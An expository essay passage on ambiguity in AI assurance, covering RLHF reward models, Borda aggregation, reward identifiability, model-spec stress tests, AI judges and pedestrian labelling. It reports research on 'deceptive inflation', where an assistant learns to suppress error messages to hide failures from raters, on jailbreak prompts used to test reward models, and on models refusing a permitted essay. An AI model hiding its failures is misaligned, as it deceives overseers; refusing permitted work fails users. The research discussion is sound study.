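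That conclusion is convincing, but it leaves open what the remaining doubt consists of. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) separate difficulties of the task from those of the AI technique. A neural network's sensitivity to tiny changes in a picture is a difficulty of the technique, and a better network might not have it. The task difficulties include writing an adequate specification, coping with unpredictable surroundings, and making decisions that call for ethical judgement. Of the last two, only the ethical decisions need involve ambiguity.

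Suppose an authority everyone accepted settled all questions of meaning about self-driving cars, including who counts as a pedestrian, when to brake for animals and how many deaths are acceptable. Six of Czarnecki and Salay's seven sources of uncertainty would remain, though labellers would disagree less. Engineers would still not know whether the test pictures represented real road conditions, what the network had learned or how often a rare combination of rain, glare and roadworks would make it fail. They would also still need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to check the death rate.

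In the reverse case, engineers would have unlimited test data, perfect sensors and a full understanding of the network, but nobody would have settled any question of meaning. The engineers could predict exactly what the car would do in every situation. They would still face a fairly short list of disputes about scooters, squirrels, how to share risk between passengers and pedestrians, and how many deaths are acceptable. Rewording or convention would settle most of the disputes about perception, but not those about how the car should act and whose safety counts for more.

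For a car, then, complexity and rare events probably account for most of the doubt. This is a judgement, since Czarnecki and Salay list measuring their seven sources and their effects as work to be done. The sources' shares of the doubt would not simply add up anyway, because ambiguity can make the other problems larger. For example, if people disagree about whether the acceptable rate is one fatal crash per 100 million miles or one per billion, they also disagree about whether the fleet must drive 300 million miles or 3 billion to show that it meets that rate.

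The second thought experiment, in which every consequence can be foreseen, leaves much more unresolved for the care assistant. Foresight would settle many families' questions, since people often disagree about care because they expect different things to happen. But under a rule that the advice must lead to results at least as good as a social worker's, someone would still have to decide whether a safer year in a place the person did not choose is better than a riskier one at home.

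## What does preference learning make of disagreement about the right answer?

Developers of AI assistants mostly leave such decisions to the people who rate the assistant's answers. They show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better, instead of writing a rule about care homes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

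### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the probability that a rater chooses A as

*P*(A over B) = e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

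Suppose raters compare two answers to the daughter who asked about her father. Answer A recommends moving him into care. Answer B sets out the considerations and leaves the choice to the family. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

That 60% could have different causes. Perhaps every rater wavers and would choose A on 60% of occasions. Perhaps 60% of raters always want A and 40% always want B. Or perhaps 20% always want A and the rest have no preference but must answer, so they pick at random and half of them choose A. The fitted gap is 0.41 in all three cases. Another million comparisons of the same kind would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which cause is the right one.

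Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average lean towards one answer. They do not reveal how far people persistently disagree, or how many have no firm preference. Two changes to the questionnaire would. Developers can ask the same person twice, and they can let raters decline to choose. For the example, the results would be:

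| Cause of the 60% | Two different raters disagree | One rater changes answer when asked again | Raters who decline, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Stable split | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Most have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Asking raters the same question twice does not always show why they disagree. Raters would also change their answer 40% of the time if half of them chose A on 80% of occasions and the other half chose it on 40%, and this could happen without any of them wanting to decline. Developers therefore need to both ask twice and let raters decline in order to identify the cause.

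The method assumes that people's first answers don't influence their second, and Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated raters. It can also need a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets cut-offs for how much persistent disagreement and how many undecided raters a question may have, and the true figures are 0.1 away from them. To guarantee sorting a single question correctly with 95% confidence, their worst-case bounds require about 61,000 single comparisons, 15,000 repeated ones and 960 answers with the option to decline. In the simulations, where the margins were wider, 512 single comparisons and at most 64 of each other type were enough to sort questions reliably.

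Existing datasets rarely allow even a rough version of this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets have several raters per item and keep each rater's labels separate. PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item.

A stable split doesn't prove that the task itself is ambiguous either, because the 40% might share a false belief about care homes. Raters also don't always have a preference before someone asks for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that how far an answer reflects a stable preference depends on the task, the content and the rater, and that researchers lack tools to measure this for a given answer.

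### A hidden election

When raters disagree, a single score has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer.

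This happens because training looks for the scores that best fit the raters' choices. Apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large, the best-fitting scores predict exactly as many wins for each answer as the raters gave it. An answer that wins more comparisons overall must therefore get a higher score.

Suppose a third reply, C, recommends that the father stay at home, and that 60% of raters rank the replies A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

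| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move him | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: set out the considerations | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: let him stay | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Every rater thinks C is worse than B, but if the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher than B.

No scores can reproduce these percentages. A beats B and C equally often, so B and C would need the same score under the Bradley-Terry formula, yet everyone prefers B to C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test for such failures, which is to add the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores that fit exist only if this sum is zero for every set of three answers. Preferences that run in a circle fail the test, and preferences with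 a consistent order can fail it too.

It isn't obvious that B should lose, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count favours consensus candidates but sometimes overrides a majority. Informed, reasonable people could accept either rule, so the choice between them belongs in the specification, but standard training makes it without anyone having to notice.

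Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Another objection is that votes don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose each applicant in the poorer 20% gains 10 points from the information, and each of the other 80% loses 1 point in wasted time. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so training teaches the assistant to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the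 ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones. Standard training does recover it when raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer. They also point out that weighting people by the strength of their preferences could be dangerous, because it would favour those with the most extreme preferences.

The Borda result describes an ideal case. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), real training obscures the voting rule because the reward model learns from only a few comparisons and has to generalise across prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that a finished reward model exactly follows Borda count or any other studied voting rule.

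### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version of their method, called distributional preference learning, the model outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the probability of a choice becomes

*P*(A over B) = Φ((*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.7, the formula predicts that 84% of choices will favour A. If A's standard deviation is 3 instead, the prediction drops to 63%. A wide range means that the score depends on something the model can't see, and more data of the same kind need not narrow it.

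They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models trained on both halves did not receive the criterion used for each pair, so it was a hidden context. The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, to check whether each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

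| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, and "low end" means the 1st percentile. The version with a mean and a standard deviation improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and lost two points of accuracy. The gain came from using the low end, since both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model when judged by their means. The experiment measured only which responses the reward models scored higher, and did not include training a chatbot on them.

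The method can estimate how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the other version it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The share was lowest on the mixture in both cases, so both versions detected the mixing. But their estimates differ widely on the same data, so the unexplained remainder does not measure the contested share *c*. The remainder also includes random error, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as a form of hidden context.

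Using the low end of the range is a value judgement too. Few people would object when it stops a chatbot from helping a criminal. In the father's case, it would probably favour B over both flat recommendations, which many developers might welcome. But at the 1st percentile, a very small group of raters can rule out an answer, even if the group is prejudiced.

### Whose score, and how reliable?

If one score can't represent everyone, developers can fit one for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small number of basic scoring functions from many raters and represents each person by a set of weights on them. With two functions, *v*₁ and *v*₂, person *n* has the reward

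*R*ₙ = *w*ₙ₁*v*₁ + *w*ₙ₂*v*₂

A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. Suppose *v*₁ measures respect for the father's wishes and *v*₂ measures his safety, although learned functions need not have such clear meanings. Answer A scores 1 on wishes and 5 on safety, while C scores 5 and 1. If the daughter's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, A gets 3.8 and C gets 2.2. If the father's are 0.8 and 0.2, A gets 1.8 and C gets 4.2. The system now correctly predicts each person's choice, but it has no basis for deciding whose weights to use.

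Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that a combined reward serves an average user who may not exist, and cites results in which personalised models did 15–30% better than others on the LaMP benchmark. The case for personalisation is strong on matters such as tone or technical detail, which affect hardly anyone but the user. On these matters, an answer that raters would have disputed can be right for the person who asked. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation may also trap people in filter bubbles or help a system manipulate them, and wants universal safety limits on it. But somebody has to set those limits, and people who disagree about the father may also disagree about whether his case falls inside them.

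*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods built for diverse preferences may still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

Other researchers estimate how unreliable a score is. A common technique is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such techniques. It counts a prediction as confident if the likely ranges of the two answers' scores don't overlap, then checks how often confident predictions are right. The model's size and the starting model used for training made the most difference.

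Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for turning such estimates into caution:

cautious score = −*β* ln(average of e^(−*r*/*β*))

If eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −3, the plain average is 1, and the cautious score with *β* = 1 is about −1.4. The cautious score approaches the average as *β* grows very large, and approaches −3, the lowest score in the ensemble, as *β* nears zero. Hahami and colleagues show that three rules earlier researchers had used by trial and error are special cases or approximations of this formula.

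The uncertainty in these two papers comes mainly from having too little data, so a reward model can be certain about a case that divides people. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between A and B, and ten reward models each learn from unlimited forced choices between the two. All ten will learn the same reward gap of 0.41, so agreement within an ensemble is not evidence that people agree.

### What unlimited data leaves open

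Now suppose that only one person's wishes count and that this person has settled ones. Even then, unlimited data may not reveal them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards fit the same data equally well. For most of the data sources they studied, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because the same behaviour is best under every reward that fits.

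Rewards that fit the same decisions can differ when the environment changes. Suppose a system learns from the decisions of an expert who places people in a care home where half of the new residents settle in. The reward could be 10 for settling and 0 for not settling, 5 for either outcome, or 0 for settling and 10 for not settling. All three fit the expert's decisions because each averages 5 per placement. In a new home where everyone settles, a placement is worth 10, 5 or 0, depending on the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment behaves differently, a reward learned from such decisions can be essentially unconstrained. Asking the expert to compare the two outcomes directly would separate these three rewards, so the ambiguity here comes from the choice of data, not the task.

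They also found that inconsistent choices can be more informative than consistent ones. If someone always picks the better option, their choices reveal only the order of the options, but if they make more mistakes when the options are close, their choices also reveal how far apart the options are. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern. If raters are split because each has a stable preference, the gap of 0.41 does not measure how strongly any of them prefers A.

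People's mistakes may have other patterns. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a system that can already predict everything a person would do and tries to work out what the person wants. It has to split the behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the process that turns wishes into actions. Suppose the father refuses to use a walking frame. He may value his independence and act sensibly, or value his safety and misjudge the risk. He may even want to fall but be bad at bringing it about. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

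Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a person wants from their actions by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well. If we reverse the person's wishes in any sensible explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever the person wants, the new explanation predicts the same actions and is about as simple. An even simpler explanation is that the person has no wishes and follows a fixed list of actions.

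Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry formula, is that people are more likely to choose the option they value more. They also note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. Shared assumptions easily rule out the possibility that a father wants to fall, but they may not settle whether he is in denial about the risk, as his daughter thinks, or has accepted it, as he says. A developer who assumed either would be taking a side in the family's argument.

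A rater may also see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater reads only a log. If the rater is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, training teaches the assistant to hide its failures, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. If the rater is too suspicious, the assistant learns to fill the log with details nobody wants to prove that it did the work, which the paper calls overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that if the top-rated behaviour isn't truly the best, the truly best behaviour isn't top-rated, and each outcome always looks the same to the rater, then the top-rated behaviour must involve at least one of these faults.

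Developers who know what raters believe about the hidden events can correct for this, sometimes completely. In the example of the overfull log, they can work out what the rater wants from the corrected feedback. In the error-hiding example they can't, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The feedback determines only the average value of the two possibilities, just as the expert's decisions gave only an average for the care home. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated tests, though Lang and colleagues put one of those successes down to luck. The rater's wishes are definite all along, so showing the rater what really happened would remove the doubt.

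### Treating the stated goal as evidence

One response to these limits is to stop treating any learned or written reward as the final goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a designer's hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it.

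Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environments she had in mind:

*P*(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the stated one. The training environment contained no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner steers it around the lava. In simulations this worked even when the designer had built no lava detector. In another test, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, and the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

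This is a useful answer to open texture, the problem of cases that nobody foresaw. The method can't determine what Alice would have said about lava, but it can identify lava as a case that her instructions did not address. A rule about advising families could likewise have authority only in situations like those its writers had considered.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, treats learning what someone wants as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so both have a reason for the human to teach it to the robot.

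In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot concluded that she strongly preferred paperclips and made 90 of them, they would be worth only 46.8. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less to her at first, but it signals that she values both about equally, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A system that assumed she always acted in her immediate interest would misread a signal like this.

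Both approaches respond to the limits on data by keeping every reward that fits and taking the remaining uncertainty into account when acting, for instance by avoiding risky actions or asking for help. Both also make an explicit assumption about how a person's choices relate to that person's wishes. This assumption may be wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. If Alice is worse at designing rewards than *β* implies, the robot will draw confident conclusions from her mistakes. The cooperative game also lets both players see the full state of the world, so it does not address the problem that Lang and colleagues studied. Solutions are also hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including one about cooking, but described real-world value alignment as still far off.

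A deeper objection is that both approaches assume there is a true reward to find. In the cooperative game, the human knows a reward that never changes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes the designer implicitly knows the true reward. But the daughter may not have formed a view yet, and talking to the assistant may help form it. If there is no fact about what she wants, the system's estimates have no true reward to converge on.

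The father's wishes count too, but the game has only one human. A possible extension, mentioned in the paper, has a robot serve several people with competing goals. The robot would need a rule for combining their rewards, and people can disagree about that rule just as they can about Borda count and majority vote. Caution may not help either. The robot can drive round the lava, but the father's case may have no answer that every judge accepts.

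### What a learned reward adds to an assurance case

A reward model can support a limited claim about a specific group of raters, a specific set of prompts and the answers they compared. Its errors can be measured on new comparisons from the same source, but disagreement among raters also lowers its measured accuracy. If raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a perfect model would match only 60% of their choices. The helpfulness model in the jailbreak experiment matched 72.6%, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the shortfall was the model's error and how much was disagreement among raters.

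*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that when preferences are unanimous, meaning one option is better in every hidden context, a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks that option higher. A higher score doesn't imply unanimity, since B outscored A although most raters preferred A. A developer can therefore use such a model to rule out unanimous opposition to a ranking, but not to show unanimous support for it.

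An assurance case must also establish whether an answer is acceptable, but comparisons show only which of two answers is better. If raters compare two dangerous replies, they will prefer the less dangerous one. The formula fixes only the gaps between scores, so no particular score means an answer is good enough. To place an answer in *a*, *b* or *c*, developers still need the format that offers raters "yes", "no" and "both".

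A range of scores can help decide which cases people should review, or when the assistant should avoid a flat recommendation. A wide range may reflect disagreement among raters, but it may also come from careless raters or a poor model. A narrow range may only mean that the raters were alike. Asking raters the same question more than once and letting them decline to answer would make the disagreement easier to interpret, but would not settle it.

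The developer should list the raters, the answers they compared, the rule for combining their choices and the assumed pattern of their mistakes among the case's explicit assumptions. For the three replies to the daughter, the developer could claim that setting out the considerations had the highest Borda count among these raters. In the same case, it should also report that 60% of them preferred the recommendation to move her father.

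## How much ambiguity has been measured?

Researchers usually estimate ambiguity by asking several judges the same question and counting how often they disagree. Suppose three people rate the advice to move the father into care, and one marks it wrong. The vote is two to one whether she clicked the wrong button, wrongly assumed that he could get a nurse at home, or knows everything the others know and still thinks his wish should prevail. Only the last reason puts the reply in the contested share *c*.

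The count can also be too low, since raters with similar backgrounds may agree where other informed people would disagree. A rate of disagreement is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on *c*. Its meaning depends on what else the researchers did, such as asking the raters again, giving them missing facts, rewording the question or collecting their reasons.

### Conflicts between principles

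Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of this kind, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They reasoned that an unclear model spec gives inconsistent signals in training, so models should behave differently in the cases it leaves open. To find such cases, they generated requests in which two values conflict.

They began with a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found Claude models expressing in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had three AI models write a request that forces a trade-off between the two values. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, so doing the task as asked conflicts with what is good for the business. The models also wrote two slanted versions of each request,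 in which the user already leans towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, of which 300,000 differed enough from one another to draw different behaviour.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of strategies for each request and value, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). An automated step then matched each answer to the closest strategy. The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divides the models more. For example, if six models score 6 and six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues used 1.5 as their threshold for high disagreement because it guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart.

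On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged widely. These totals don't show that any particular spec is ambiguous, because Anthropic and OpenAI may want different things from their models.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the five OpenAI models, which share one published spec, the Model Spec. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole spec and marked each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous.

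| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests that divided the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests that divided the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues grouped requests by how far the responses of five OpenAI models diverged. All five models failed to comply with the spec on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. They take this as a sign of faults in the spec, because if five models respond differently and none complies, there may be no way to comply. They describe requests for information that could be dangerous but also has uses in research, where answering breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the rule to assume users mean well.

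But five models can also fail together because they all violate a clear rule. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec, models should present any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between this instruction and the spec's accuracy requirement. The refusals could equally have come from training, even though the text was clear enough.

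The judges' own disagreements come closer to measuring ambiguity, since all three had the same text and the same response in front of them. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the responses, or 72.2% on average. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

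*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges flagged about 40% of responses on average. Judges who flagged 40% at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. These judges agreed 72.2% of the time, so *κ* = (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42. This is moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The same figures show how often the panel split. When three judges split over a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree. An average disagreement of 27.8% per pair therefore means that one judge dissented on about 42% of the responses. (The resemblance to the kappa is a coincidence.)

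Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' reasoning and concluded that most of the splits came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the response because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less factual. Reasonable people could accept either reading of "factual". In another case, the judges differed over whether a simplified explanation of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer about financial advice. This ambiguity comes from the Model Spec's wording rather than the task, since one more sentence in the spec would settle it and hardly anyone would object to the addition.

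The 42% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AI models wrote the requests to force conflicts and the study doesn't estimate how often real users ask such things. Even among these requests, all five OpenAI models gave passing responses to three quarters of a random sample. The result also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. If one judge's objection fails a response, the share of the most divisive requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. No panel of people judged the same responses, so it is unknown whether informed humans would have disagreed about the same ones.

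Some of the divergence between the twelve models may also be arbitrary. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to compare values in the abstract and let them answer "equal" or "depends". The models gave one of those two answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model. A model with no firm priority between two values still has to write something for the user with the board meeting, and what it writes may not reflect any reading of its spec.

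### Single rules and several judges

In *BMMS* (November 2026), Rhodes and Singer tested rules one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They extracted 1,003 obligations from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and nine other documents, mostly regulations and guidance. They kept those that an AI could obey or break in a single response. For each one, they gave an AI model four prompts, ranging from a plain request to one that pressed it to break the rule. One AI judge scored all the responses, and AI judges from two other companies rescored a sample.

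The three judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order but disagreed about how well each had done. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model's score varied by up to 0.22 depending on the judge. The judges also disagreed about how often models broke rules that the Model Spec states with words like "must". GPT-4o, by then an old model, broke these rules on 35.0% of prompts according to the main judge, and on 22.5% and 42.5% according to the other two. In a matched comparison, the newer GPT-5.5 broke them less often than GPT-4o (31.7% against 41.5%).

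Part of this spread comes from differences in how strict the judges are. OpenAI's judge scored models 0.098 lower on average than the main judge, and Google's scored them 0.037 higher. Such differences can also reflect ambiguity when a spec doesn't say how serious a lapse must be before it counts. Another part of the spread may come from lost context. Rhodes and Singer found that their extraction tended to drop a rule's qualifications, so a response could obey the original rule and still fail the simplified version.

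The judges agreed on 84% of the responses from Claude models but only 64% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rhodes and Singer attribute the gap to weaker models giving more borderline responses. If so, a developer can reduce the share of responses that judges disagree on by training a model to avoid borderline behaviour, without changing the spec.

### Agreement between AI judges

Studies with AI judges are cheap, but agreement between the judges doesn't show that a question is clear. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a pilot study in astronomy in which two advanced models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items (kappa 0.60). The kappa for human raters was only 0.17. The models' results alone would have made the categories look fairly reliable. The models may have agreed because they learned similar habits from similar training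 data, while the people had no common understanding of the labels. The study recommends using fewer labels, with criteria that a rater can check.

AI judges can also disagree because they lack context. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared four judge models' verdicts on whether AI agents had handled private information properly. Each pair of judges agreed more often after seeing people's comments on other responses to the same prompt. The comments may have supplied facts about what people expect to stay private. They may also have given all four judges the same opinion to copy, which would raise agreement without making anything clearer. The judges also moved closer to the researchers' own carefully assigned labels, but that supports the first explanation only if those labels were right.

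### Many people looking at one picture

With images, researchers can sometimes check whether a question had a right answer. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) re-examined the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes. Instead of asking whether an object was a pedestrian, they asked two easier questions: whether it was a real human, and what the person was doing. Eleven people answered each question, and when their answers differed, the researchers collected eleven more. After merging duplicate boxes, they had an average of about 48 answers per object.

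More answers give a more precise estimate of how people are divided. The 95% confidence interval for the share who saw a pedestrian was 0.41 wide with 11 answers and 0.24 wide with 48. The cheapest method, 11 answers to the single question, produced several hundred labelling mistakes that the longer procedure avoided. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from better questions and how much from more answers.

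In a set of 1,497 pictures, the original labels missed 228 pedestrians if 50% support among labellers is enough to count someone as a pedestrian, but 97 if 80% is required. Those 97 were fairly clear oversights, and whether the other 131 count as pedestrians depends on how much doubt one tolerates. The labellers largely agreed on most objects in the collection, though.

The same group then extended the method to four collections of street scenes and everyday pictures. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had at least eleven people choose a class for each object or answer "can't solve". They found 60% more objects in KITTI than its original labels contained, and 40% more in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Most faults in the labels were missing objects, many of them small, partly hidden or in crowds that the original labellers had deliberately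 skipped. Wrong classes were far rarer, at between 0.1% and 2.6% of the original labels, but this count excludes objects for which no class won more than half the votes.

The labellers took about two seconds per answer. To check whether haste caused their disagreements, experts sorted a sample of objects into clear, doubtful and wrong. The labellers' average support for the proposed class was 74% to 84% for the clear objects, 39% to 45% for the doubtful ones and 17% to 29% for the wrong ones. The labellers therefore tended to disagree where experts also had doubts, which careless clicking would not explain.

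Labellers in a hurry can also agree falsely by accepting a suggested answer. Showing labellers a suggested class for kitchen items in COCO raised support for that class by about 17 percentage points compared with showing no suggestion. Suggestions had no such effect in KITTI. A study that suggests answers may therefore find less ambiguity than there is.

Experts who look at the same picture can confirm that its label is doubtful, but not why. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of doubt in pedestrian labels: poor visibility and unclear definitions. A common convention makes anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian, and anyone with both feet on a vehicle a rider. By this rule, a child gliding on a scooter is a rider. But if a parked car hides the child's feet, labellers who apply this rule will still disagree about whether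 a foot is on the ground, which the next frame of the video might show.

Schwirten and colleagues measured ambiguity with a score that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that, of *N* people asked whether a shape is human, *y* say yes, *n* say no and *u* can't tell. Then

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − *u*/*N*) × 2 × |*y*/(*y* + *n*) − 1/2|

The score is 0.5 if 10 of 20 people say yes and 10 can't tell, and also if 15 say yes and 5 say no. In the first case nobody disagrees, and a better picture would probably help. In the second, everyone has a definite answer, but 5 disagree with the other 15. The two cases can be told apart from the individual answers but not from the score. In this study, even those answers were a trained model's predictions of how people would have voted.

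The score still had a practical use. When the researchers removed the most ambiguous pictures from the training data, the pedestrian detector raised fewer false alarms. But it was also worse at detecting people who were mostly hidden, whom it is most dangerous for a car to miss.

Other researchers have tried to recognise mistakes from the pattern of votes. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) had five people label each road user, and usually treated a four-to-one vote as one person's error. In one picture this was plainly right, because the dissenter had swapped the labels for a pedestrian and the bicycle next to it. It is risky as a general rule, because careful people can also split this way. If 20% of them hold the minority view, five chosen at random will split four to one about 41% of the time (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). Asking the lone dissenter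 again would help identify slips.

### Bayes error

No detector can always be right about a shape in fog, however much data its developers train it on. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on given inputs is called the Bayes error. Let *η*(*x*) be the probability that picture *x* shows a pedestrian, given only what is visible in it. The best possible guess is the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability *η*(*x*) or 1 − *η*(*x*), whichever is smaller. Averaging over all pictures gives

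Bayes error = average of min(*η*(*x*), 1 − *η*(*x*))

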